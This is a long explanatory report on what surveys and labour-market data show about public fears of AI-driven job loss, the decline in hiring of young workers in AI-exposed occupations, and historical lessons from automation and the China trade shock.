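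Balietti and Marino-Fages warn against reading the survey link as cause and effect, and their results support the warning. But a few minutes of writing and role-play shifted beliefs only modestly, and the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the difference in giving may come from people who had just written about shared success. The money also went abroad, and most people in Britain are rich by world standards. A support agent who thinks an AI company has profited at workers' expense would be asking for money, not giving it away. For AI, the experiment mainly casts doubt on the idea that a politician who persuades voters that the economy is zero-sum will also make them want more redistribution, since they may just become less generous.

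Neither study asked about AI, so they are relevant to it only if people who see trade and immigration as zero-sum see AI the same way. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, gives one reason to expect some similarity: both AI and globalization promise lower prices and new jobs but also displace workers. But AI has no nationality, so some voters may resent it less than a foreign factory.

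### What people think AI does to workers and customers

A YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 provides better evidence on AI itself. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, uses the survey to study causal beliefs, meaning beliefs about how AI affects workers, consumers and firms. The survey asked whether AI would help workers or replace them and whether it would raise or lower wages and hiring (Magistro, 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). It also asked about prices and product quality (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

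The team sorted people by latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups whose members tend to answer similarly. The researchers choose the number of groups. A computer then finds the group sizes, and the chance of each answer within each group, that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people say AI will replace workers and 70% say it will raise prices. In the second, the shares are 20% and 30%. The method assumes that within each group, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answer to the other. The chance that a random person belongs to the first group and says both things is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.28. For the second group it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03. Someone who says both therefore has about a 90% chance of belonging to the first group (0.28 ÷ 0.31).

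The team settled on four types and named them.

| Type | What they believe about AI | Policies they tend to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Complementers | It makes workers more capable | Retraining and wage insurance |
| Substituters | It replaces workers | Taxes on automation, limits on immigration, heavy regulation of AI |
| Skeptics | They doubt its promised effects | No distinct set reported |
| Uncertains | They don't know what it will do | No distinct set reported |

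Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker has to take a job at lower pay. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarizes Magistro's next project, describes Skeptics a little differently, as people who lack decisive views. That makes them hard to tell apart from Uncertains. The types are more a convenient summary than a discovery of four kinds of people, because the method could sort people into groups even if their opinions ran smoothly from hopeful to fearful.

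Borwein and colleagues report that "a significant portion of the public" sees AI as a threat to consumers as well as to workers. Economists expect competition to make firms pass much of the savings from AI on to customers as lower prices, but people who expect AI to harm consumers do not believe this. If owners kept the savings, their spending could still create jobs, so this disagreement is mainly about who gets the money. Economists can test the public's belief by seeing whether firms that adopt AI lower their prices.

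People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Substituters' support for immigration limits is harder to interpret, since those limits don't keep out software. Some may be committing the lump-of-labor fallacy, while others may expect machines to do most new work and want less competition for what remains.

Combining a tax on automation with limits on immigration also fits zero-sum thinking, which goes with a mixture of left-wing and right-wing policies. Yet Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI were already dividing voters along party lines, whereas Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinking mostly was not. Both can be true, because a voter may have a general sense that one person's gain is another's loss but take a cue from a party about whether AI is an example. In that case, the partisan divide over AI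 could shift if the parties changed their message. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports that local politicians in Canada hold different causal beliefs from their constituents.

The survey is also three years old. In November 2023, most respondents had little experience of AI at work, and AI agents were not yet in common use. Magistro and two of her colleagues now plan to track how the four types change, using four more surveys of 2,000 Americans each.

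### What people would lose besides pay

So far the disagreement has been about money, which governments could in principle move from winners to losers. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) doubts that money would be enough. Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with DeepMind's support. He grouped workers by what they mainly value in their jobs. A third valued the work itself, because it gave them a sense of purpose, taught them something or contributed to society. Another 26% mainly valued pay and benefits, 23% the company of other people, and 17% recognition and prestige. These shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers.

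This complicates Caplan's charge of make-work bias. If a third of workers value their work for its own sake, some of what he counts as bias is a preference, and automating that work takes away something they value. Economists can account for this by adding the value workers place on the work itself to what they lose when displaced, but doing so requires an estimate of that value.

Jacobs asked people how much guaranteed income it would take for them to leave their jobs by choice. Most would leave for their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners. The typical worker who values the work itself wanted 80% of current pay, compared with 70% for those who work mainly for the money and 60% for those who work for status. Those who work for status may ask for less because they don't plan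 to stop working. More than half of them said they would start a business, look for another job or do other formal work, while 79% of those who work for money would turn to leisure or travel.

For most people, then, enough money would make up for leaving, but the amounts are large. Many workers said they would need 70% or 80% of their salary, while a basic income of $1,000 a month would replace only 24% of a $50,000 salary. The question was also about leaving voluntarily. A nurse replaced by a machine that does the job better might get as much money as one who retires on a good pension, but she wouldn't know, as the retiree does, that the hospital wanted her to stay. No amount of money may make up for that, and the survey doesn't show how many people would feel this way.

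Differences between the groups also shrink when Jacobs accounts for income, occupation and country. Workers who value the work itself then wanted only about two percentage points more of their pay than those who work for money, or five to six points more when he also accounted for people who refused every offer. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs asked for less, and the drop was steepest among those who valued the work itself or the company. These workers may be bargaining from a weaker position, or people who already care less about their jobs may find it easier to imagine losing them. Jacobs says his data can't show the direction of cause and effect.

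Attachment to work does seem to affect political reactions. People who work for money were the most negative about AI's political effects to begin with and the most in favor of redistribution. But those who valued purpose, company or status became more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged" when they expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry. This part of the survey is about AI, whereas the offers of guaranteed income measure attachment to work in general.

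A wish to keep working might also help explain why more of Karger and colleagues' public sample supported a job guarantee than a basic income. But people may prefer the guarantee because they dislike paying others who don't work. And a guaranteed job that exists only to keep someone busy would give people little of the purpose that Jacobs's respondents said they valued.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

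Chinoy and colleagues hold that zero-sum thinking can be accurate, as in a village with a fixed amount of land or an economy that has stopped growing, but that it can persist after those conditions change. Only parts of the dispute over AI are zero-sum.

If a firm saves $4 million this year by using AI, any of that money paid to shareholders can't also go to staff or customers. A customer support worker who thinks a bigger dividend means a smaller raise is right. The worker would be wrong only to conclude that the rest of the country must be $4 million poorer, because the saving wouldn't exist without the software.

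The outcome can be worse than zero-sum when workers earn rents, meaning pay above what it takes to keep them in a job. Suppose a union worker earns $60,000 and could earn $45,000 elsewhere, and software can do the job for $58,000. If the firm switches, it gains $2,000 and the worker loses $15,000, a combined loss of $13,000. The country loses the same amount, because it uses $58,000 worth of computing and electricity to free a worker who produces $45,000 worth of something else. If the software cost $30,000, the firm would gain $30,000 and the worker would still lose $15,000. The worker's complaint is equally justified in both cases, but only in the second could the firm cover the loss and still come out ahead.

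Status is zero-sum when it depends on rank, because economic growth can't put everyone in the top tenth. If AI lets anyone write good software, programmers lose standing to people in other occupations. Housing is similar in a city that can't build more of it. When owners of AI companies get richer and bid for the same apartments, a teacher whose salary hasn't changed may have to move farther out.

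The zero-sum belief is false for a whole economy's output over the long run. Almost everyone in today's rich countries lives better than people did two centuries ago, and their gains did not come from taking a larger share of a fixed total. The belief is also false in models where full automation makes wages collapse, though it is closer to the truth there. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 150 while workers' income falls from 60 to 45. Owners gain 65 and workers lose 15. Total income has grown, so the economy is not zero-sum, but workers who feared that others would get rich while they got poorer would have been right.

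In the earlier, milder example, national income also rose to 150, but workers' pay rose to 75. Whether the owners gained at the workers' expense depends on what we compare that pay with. Workers have 15 more than before the machines arrived, but 15 less than if they had kept their 60% share. An economist who makes the first comparison and a support agent who makes the second can disagree about whether the workers lost, even if they agree on every number.

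## Whether workers' fears match the job losses seen so far

The average American worker estimates a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request) within two years. Through late 2025, layoffs had not measurably risen in the occupations where AI can help most. But young people are getting fewer jobs in those occupations, and a survey question about losing a job doesn't capture that.

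The 20% figure comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 25,146 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job because of generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

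Most workers are less worried than these averages suggest. Among non-users, 53% put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of users, so a worried minority pulls up the average. One user in ten gave a figure above 50%. The surveys also provide less data on non-users than their size implies, because Hartley and colleagues asked non-users about job loss only in the last wave, in March 2026.

### How large a 20% risk is

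People lose jobs for many reasons, so the 20% means little without a normal rate to compare it with. Hartley and colleagues give several inconsistent rates. In their introduction, they write that workers expect a 16–18% chance each year of losing a job for any reason. Later they cite a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which workers expected a 13% chance over the next year, and a government survey in which 16% lost a job within a year. In their conclusion, they write that the 20% slightly exceeds the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes.

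The introduction compares a two-year risk with a one-year risk, which makes the fear of AI look larger than it is. If every worker had a 16% chance of losing a job each year, 29% would lose one within two years (1 − 0.84²). The true two-year figure is probably lower, because some people lose jobs repeatedly, but it can't be below 16%. A 20% risk from AI is therefore roughly as large as the normal risk from all causes. For the average worker to be right, AI would have to cause most of the usual number of job losses or roughly double the total.

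### What the layoff data can rule out

Hartley and colleagues tested workers' fears by comparing occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were replacing workers, job postings should have fallen more, and layoffs risen more, in occupations with higher AI exposure. Their main exposure score, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the share of an occupation's work that people could finish in half the time with a language model's help, without losing quality.

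They then translated exposure into the share of workers likely to use AI. For each ten percentage points of extra use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The monthly chance of going from a job to unemployment, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both results could easily be due to chance, but the data rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise of more than about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly chance of becoming unemployed.

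At the upper limit, an extra 0.37 points a month would add up to about 8.5% of workers over two years, and even the best estimate of 0.14 points would add up to 3.3%. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, only five points above the 16% in less exposed ones. If AI use is about ten points more common in the more exposed occupations, the data can't rule out a difference that large. The method also can't test whether the overall level of fear is justified, because it would miss any layoffs that AI caused equally in all occupations.

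The larger problem is timing. A two-year forecast made in March 2026 runs to March 2028, but the layoff data end in November 2025 and the postings data end in February 2025, about when Hartley and colleagues first asked about job loss. They write that the fears "are not borne out," which is true so far, but the data can't refute a forecast whose period has barely begun. They concede in their conclusion that they can't tell whether workers have foreseen losses still to come or misread their own experience.

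A more recent survey also found few losses. Dixon reports in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* that YouGov asked 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI. The survey left out people who were still unemployed, so it probably understates the losses. But 3% in three and a half years is less than 1% a year, while a 20% risk over two years is more than 10% a year.

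### Whether people learn to fear AI by using it

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from using AI what it can replace. Among users in the same broad occupational group and with similar backgrounds, those who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk of losing their job about three points higher. Fear also varied with the task. Of the more fearful users, 17% used AI for programming, compared with 13% of the less fearful ones. For writing, the shares were 34% and 49%. A programmer who watches AI write working code sees it do the central part of the job, rather than help with a smaller task such as tidying up an email.

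This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it. Workers who already fear replacement may use AI more to keep up, and broad groups such as computer occupations contain jobs that differ greatly in how much of the work AI can do. The more fearful users were also more likely to use AI for equipment maintenance, which a chatbot can't do by itself. Marketing agents were among the most likely to use AI for writing, yet those who used it put their risk at 38%. That would make sense if people worry when AI does the main part of their own job, whether writing or code, but the survey included only 14 marketing agents.

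A survey of more than 1,500 American workers seems to contradict this account. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the research organization Economic Innovation Group, people who did not use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. The group suggests that using AI may calm people by showing them its limits.

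The two surveys asked different questions, however. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the chance of losing a job, while the Economic Innovation Group asked people whether AI was a threat to their career, an opportunity, or neither. Suppose a programmer who uses AI all day sees a 25% chance of losing the job and a 50% chance of a promotion, while a cashier who never uses AI sees a 10% chance of losing the job and nothing to gain. The programmer reports the higher risk but would probably call AI an opportunity, and the cashier would call it a threat.

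The surveys also defined users differently. The Economic Innovation Group included people who use AI only in their personal lives, so it counted 64% of its sample as users, but only 36% used AI at work. People learn little about whether AI could do their jobs by using it for personal tasks such as planning vacations.

These differences could explain the whole conflict, but nobody has asked the same workers both questions. Neither survey followed people from before they started using AI. People who dislike AI may avoid it, which would make non-users look more worried, and employers may push AI hardest in the jobs it does best, which would make users look more worried.

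Workers' fears about AI may partly reflect how they feel about the economy in general. Those who thought good jobs were hard to find, or that America no longer valued hard work, were more likely to see AI as a threat. In the Economic Innovation Group's model, such beliefs accounted for 45% of the explained differences in how much workers worried about their own careers, compared with 37–38% for AI use.

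### Fewer jobs for young people

The clearest change so far has been among the youngest workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

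Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying more of them off. If 20 of a firm's 100 junior employees leave in a year and it hires only 10 replacements, it ends the year with 90 without dismissing anyone. The graduates it turned away may study longer, take other work or keep looking, but they don't appear in layoff statistics.

The change also has little effect on total employment, because it involves few jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. If this age group held 8% of all jobs, its exposed workers held about 4.6%, and an 11% fall in their employment removed only 0.5% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period. That figure somewhat overstates growth, since the sample contains only firms that survived, but a 0.5% loss is still hard to notice against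 it.

Unemployment figures by occupation can be misleading for a similar reason. Erika McEntarfer, who until recently ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that unemployment was rising "much more slowly" in the most exposed occupations than elsewhere, according to *AI's on the job*, SIEPR's account of a 2026 Stanford conference. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked don't count toward any occupation. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

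### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank to 9 points. After they also accounted for remote work and rising interest rates, it was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Employers may need fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be reducing the need for them because it is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach.

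Other evidence on whether AI caused the employment gap is mixed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes rates a less likely cause. But employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records, which overrepresent large firms.

A more direct test is possible in Denmark, where researchers know which employers encourage AI use. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By December 2024, using chatbots had not changed workers' average earnings or hours by more than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that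 encouraged chatbots than at others.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early drop in hiring. It isn't conclusive, because firms without AI may also have stopped hiring if they expected to need fewer people, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use. Humlum and Vestergaard did find, however, that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. This is the reinstatement effect on a small scale. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

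In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and links automation to remote work. In the American data, though, accounting for remote work alone reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

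The fall in French hiring overstates the loss of jobs, because fewer contracts were also ending. A firm that loses fewer people needs fewer recruits to stay the same size. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. Fewer openings still make it harder for graduates to find work, since they need somebody to leave or a firm to grow.

The Canadian evidence gives more reason to suspect other causes. A Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found the weakness mainly among teenagers, more than a fifth of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers compete for the office jobs that AI does best. An earlier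 Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), lists the recovery from the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States as possible influences. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations were finding it harder than before to get work, though workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. The American payroll records show the same pattern.

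Call centers are a useful check because AI can do so much of their work. Revelio Labs reported that their worldwide employment fell 5.3%, far less than the one in five jobs that the average American worker's fear would imply, though some countries may have lost a much larger share.

### How to measure exposure to AI

Most of these results depend on each occupation's AI exposure score, and a different score can change the answer. Hartley and colleagues repeated their analysis with a score that the AI company Anthropic bases largely on how people use its model Claude. With this score, job postings fell by 11% for each ten points of extra AI use, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. In their conclusion, they describe the findings as holding up under a different exposure score, which is true for layoffs but not for postings.

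They distrust the Anthropic score because firms in trouble may adopt AI to cut costs. Falling demand could then cause both heavy AI use and weak hiring. The Eloundou score avoids this problem because it rates whether AI could do a task, not whether people use it, but people don't necessarily use AI for every task it could do. Office and administrative workers, for example, use AI less than the score predicts, and managers use it more.

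A high score also doesn't show whether AI replaces people or helps them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate requests that hand a task over to Claude from requests to work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, with no similar decline where they mostly worked with the AI. This supports the distinction that complementers and substituters make in the YouGov survey, although Claude's users may not be typical of all workers.

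### Which jobs people expect AI to take

People may be wrong about which jobs are at risk even if they are right about how many. In *Predicting the Future of Work*, a study of beliefs about automation, 4,388 people assessed 542 occupations and agreed with experts on only some of them. A job's prestige strongly predicted what people thought would happen to it, but often predicted the experts' view poorly.

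Generative AI handles documents better than plumbing or patient care, so it is likely to surprise people who assume that respected professions are safe. In Hartley and colleagues' surveys, lawyers who used AI at work put their risk of losing their job at 11%, compared with 34% among cashiers who used it at work. The data include only 69 lawyers and 23 cashiers, and lawyers may have good reasons for confidence, such as laws that reserve some work for them.

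Workers seem to consider exposure to AI when they judge their own jobs, since those in more exposed occupations rate their chances of job loss higher. They know their own daily tasks, but may know little about other people's jobs beyond their reputation. The public could still be right where it disagrees with experts, because expert rankings are also forecasts, and Indeed's panel was split over software development.

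### What would settle the question by 2028

The data so far support the belief that it has become harder to start a career in occupations exposed to AI. They don't support the belief that AI is the main reason, or that it is already putting large numbers of people out of work. By March 2028 it should be clear whether the average worker's forecast was right.

About 160 million Americans have jobs, so a 20% risk of losing a job to AI within two years would mean about 32 million people losing one. If these losses came on top of the usual ones and everyone affected spent time unemployed, the monthly chance of going from a job to unemployment would rise from about 1.1% to about 2%. A rise that large would be noticeable without exposure scores. A smaller one would be harder to interpret, and researchers would do better to go back to the people surveyed in March 2026 and ask what happened to their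 jobs.

| Belief | Data that would support it by 2028 | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is keeping young people out of good jobs | Hiring of young people falls more at firms that use AI agents than at similar firms that don't | The gap closes when hiring recovers generally, or is equally large at firms without AI |
| AI will take many existing jobs | Layoffs rise most where people hand whole tasks over to AI | Layoffs stay near their usual rate even as AI use spreads |
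| AI will reduce the total number of jobs | The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job falls without a recession | That share holds steady while AI does much more work |
| Prestigious jobs are safer | Employment of lawyers and analysts holds up better than that of cashiers and drivers | Employment falls first in the prestigious occupations |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). If the young workers in their records are merely starting late, their employment in AI-exposed occupations should recover as they reach their late twenties. If it doesn't, the employment gap will move into older age groups.

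Employers' expectations are closer to workers' fears than the layoff data are. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 firms the French central bank surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The firms also expected higher productivity but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will have less extra money to spend than economists usually assume, so their spending will create fewer jobs elsewhere.

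## What earlier technology and trade shocks did to workers

AI is too new for anyone to know whether the people it displaces will recover, or how long that will take. Earlier machines and a sudden rise in imports from China displaced workers long enough ago that economists have followed some of them for a decade or more. In most of these cases, as economists had predicted, the country as a whole ended up with at least as many jobs as before. But many of the workers who lost their jobs never caught up with similar people who kept theirs.

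### Scares about mass unemployment

Predictions that machines would leave whole countries without work have a poor record. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) describe three recurring fears about technology: that machines will replace workers, that they will make human life morally worse, and that progress is running out. In the 1930s people worried about both the first and the third, although machines are unlikely to abolish work if invention has stopped.

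By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. The British economist John Maynard Keynes had popularized the term "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, but he thought the problem was temporary and expected people to work fifteen hours a week within a century. The American economist Alvin Hansen feared in a 1938 book that invention and population growth were both exhausted and that economic growth was over. Then the government began spending heavily on the war, and unemployment fell below 2% by 1943, even though factories had more machines than ever. This suggests that people had been out of work mainly because customers were buying too little.

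The fear returned around 1960, when American unemployment approached 7% and firms were installing their first computers. In 1964 a group that included the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner warned President Lyndon Johnson that automated machines would soon produce almost everything with little human labor. A national commission concluded in 1966 that weak spending was a much more important cause of unemployment than automation. By 1969 unemployment was 3.5%, and about 12 million more Americans had jobs than in 1961.

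Some economists therefore raised alarms while others offered reassurance. The alarms were wrong for the country as a whole, but not for every region. Employment in America's main coal fields fell by more than half during the 1950s, as machines replaced miners and customers switched to oil and gas. A West Virginia miner had good reason to expect to lose his job, even though the national economy was about to create millions of others.

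### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists who want to reassure people often mention bank tellers. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to figures from the economist James Bessen cited in Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches grew by 43%, according to Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs*.

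These figures are a little less encouraging than the usual account. With 13 tellers per branch for every 20 before, and 43% more branches, urban banks would have needed about 7% fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Nationally, the number of tellers grew by 5% while total employment grew by about 27%, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a sixth. Cash machines also weren't the only reason banks opened more branches, because states and then Congress were lifting legal limits on where they could open them.

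US bank teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to about 340,000 jobs, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The US had more than 90,000 bank branches in 2010 and has since lost roughly 20,000 of them (Richmond Fed, 2025). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller employment to fall another 13% by 2035, as eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* reports.

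The later fall is consistent with Bessen's explanation. Cash machines took over one task inside branches and made them more profitable, but banking apps let customers do without the branch. So evidence that one technology has not yet reduced employment in an occupation is little help in predicting the effect of the next one. The delay still mattered a great deal to tellers, since someone who started at 25 in 1985 was already 50 when the decline began.

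### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused England's industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) argues that this was fairly accurate. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers did gain from the machines over the whole period, but on Allen's figures the average real wage did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. Someone who started work in 1800 could have spent most of their working life without seeing average real wages rise.

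Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital. The new technology raised the gross return on capital from about 10% a year to more than 20%, and owners invested part of their profits in more mills and machines. Once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages rose along with output. Wages recover in a similar way in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, but the adjustment takes about ten years in their illustration, compared with several decades in Britain.

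Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the figures with newer estimates of national output and disputed that workers' share of income fell.

| Measure | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 38% |
| Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | 12% | 18% |
| Labor share in 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Labor share in 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

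The two labor shares differ so much because of the prices used to calculate them. To measure workers' living standards, economists compare wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as bread and rent. To measure workers' share of national income, they should compare wages with the prices of what the country produces. Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper, so the amount of British output that a week's wages could buy grew faster than the amount of groceries. Allen had no good yearly series for output prices and used the cost of living for both measures.

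By Crafts's figures, profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners, and wages grew slowly because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. The population was also growing more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts therefore advises economists to look elsewhere for a historical example of machines sharply reducing the labor share. Other researchers find that wages grew faster, by 35% or even 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but neither Allen nor Crafts thinks those wage series are better.

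There is fairly strong evidence that most workers waited decades for a substantial raise, but only weak evidence that capitalists took a growing share at their expense. Workers who competed directly with machines fared worse than the average. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and the 1830s as power looms spread, and later rises in the average wage did not make up for this within their working lives.

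### The women who connected telephone calls

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed dial phones and mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, usually converting each smaller city all at once. Cities converted at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that had lost their operators with cities that still had them.

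After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, White, American-born women, the group AT&T hired from. Because most operators stayed only a few years, the lost openings could have given a first job to as many as 10 to 15% of the young women in some age groups.

The young women who came of age after the conversion were nevertheless just as likely to have jobs. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though wage data from the period are limited. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They interpret these jobs as new work for people whom automation had made available, and their findings are some of the best historical evidence for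 the reinstatement effect. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire.

The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them to the next census using family trees from a genealogy website, because women often changed their surnames when they married. Ten years later, operators over 25 in converted cities were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities without a conversion. Among operators of all ages who still worked, those in converted cities had on average moved to occupations that paid 5% less, while those elsewhere had moved to occupations that paid 8% more. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women had left paid work when they married.

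A 30-year-old operator who hoped to make a career at the switchboard had good reason to worry about the conversion, even though it did no visible harm to the city's employment rate for young women.

### The China shock

The clearest test of economists' models comes from trade. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, and American factories that made furniture, clothing or electronics faced much cheaper competitors. For a furniture worker, this is like the arrival of a new machine, because customers can get the same chair with less American labor.

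Economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to do only modest harm, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) explains the reasoning with the example of furniture factories closing in North Hickory, North Carolina. If the workers can easily move or change industries, they will compete for jobs with similarly skilled people across the country. Wages for such work then fall slightly everywhere, and the furniture workers lose little more than a service worker in Houston or Miami.

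The researchers tested this by dividing the United States into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and comparing zones whose industries faced heavy competition from Chinese imports with zones whose industries did not. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, so they used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity.

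Manufacturing jobs disappeared in the areas exposed to imports from China, and too few other jobs replaced them. Those imports leveled off around 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019. By then, the share of adults with any job had fallen 86% as much as the share with manufacturing jobs. Few people had moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39.

Later work with individual employment records found that employment recovered, but most of the original workers did not benefit. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that by 2013 new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the number lost in manufacturing. Employment then grew faster in the exposed zones than elsewhere, but the population grew even faster, so the share of adults with a job stayed low. About two thirds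 of the job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. In 2000, many of the people who took the new jobs were still children or had not yet worked in the United States.

Most of the original manufacturing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere. Others stopped working, and relatively few moved into services. Manufacturing workers in exposed zones also became less likely to leave the area than those in unexposed zones, the opposite of what the models had predicted. Workers who had started in the best-paid third had mostly caught up by 2019, while employment fell sharply among those who had started in the lowest-paid third.

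### Objections to the China estimates

The comparison shows how exposed places did relative to others, not how the country did overall. Suppose an exposed zone loses 3% of its jobs to imports, while a zone three times as large gains 1% because cheap Chinese parts help its firms. The comparison finds a gap of four percentage points, but the country has lost no jobs. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 1.5 to 2 million jobs, to China. *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that estimates of national job losses wrongly treat the gap between places as the national effect. It also lists several studies that reduce the estimated local effect on manufacturing by half or more, and points out that Vietnam or other countries might have sold Americans the same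 goods if China had not.

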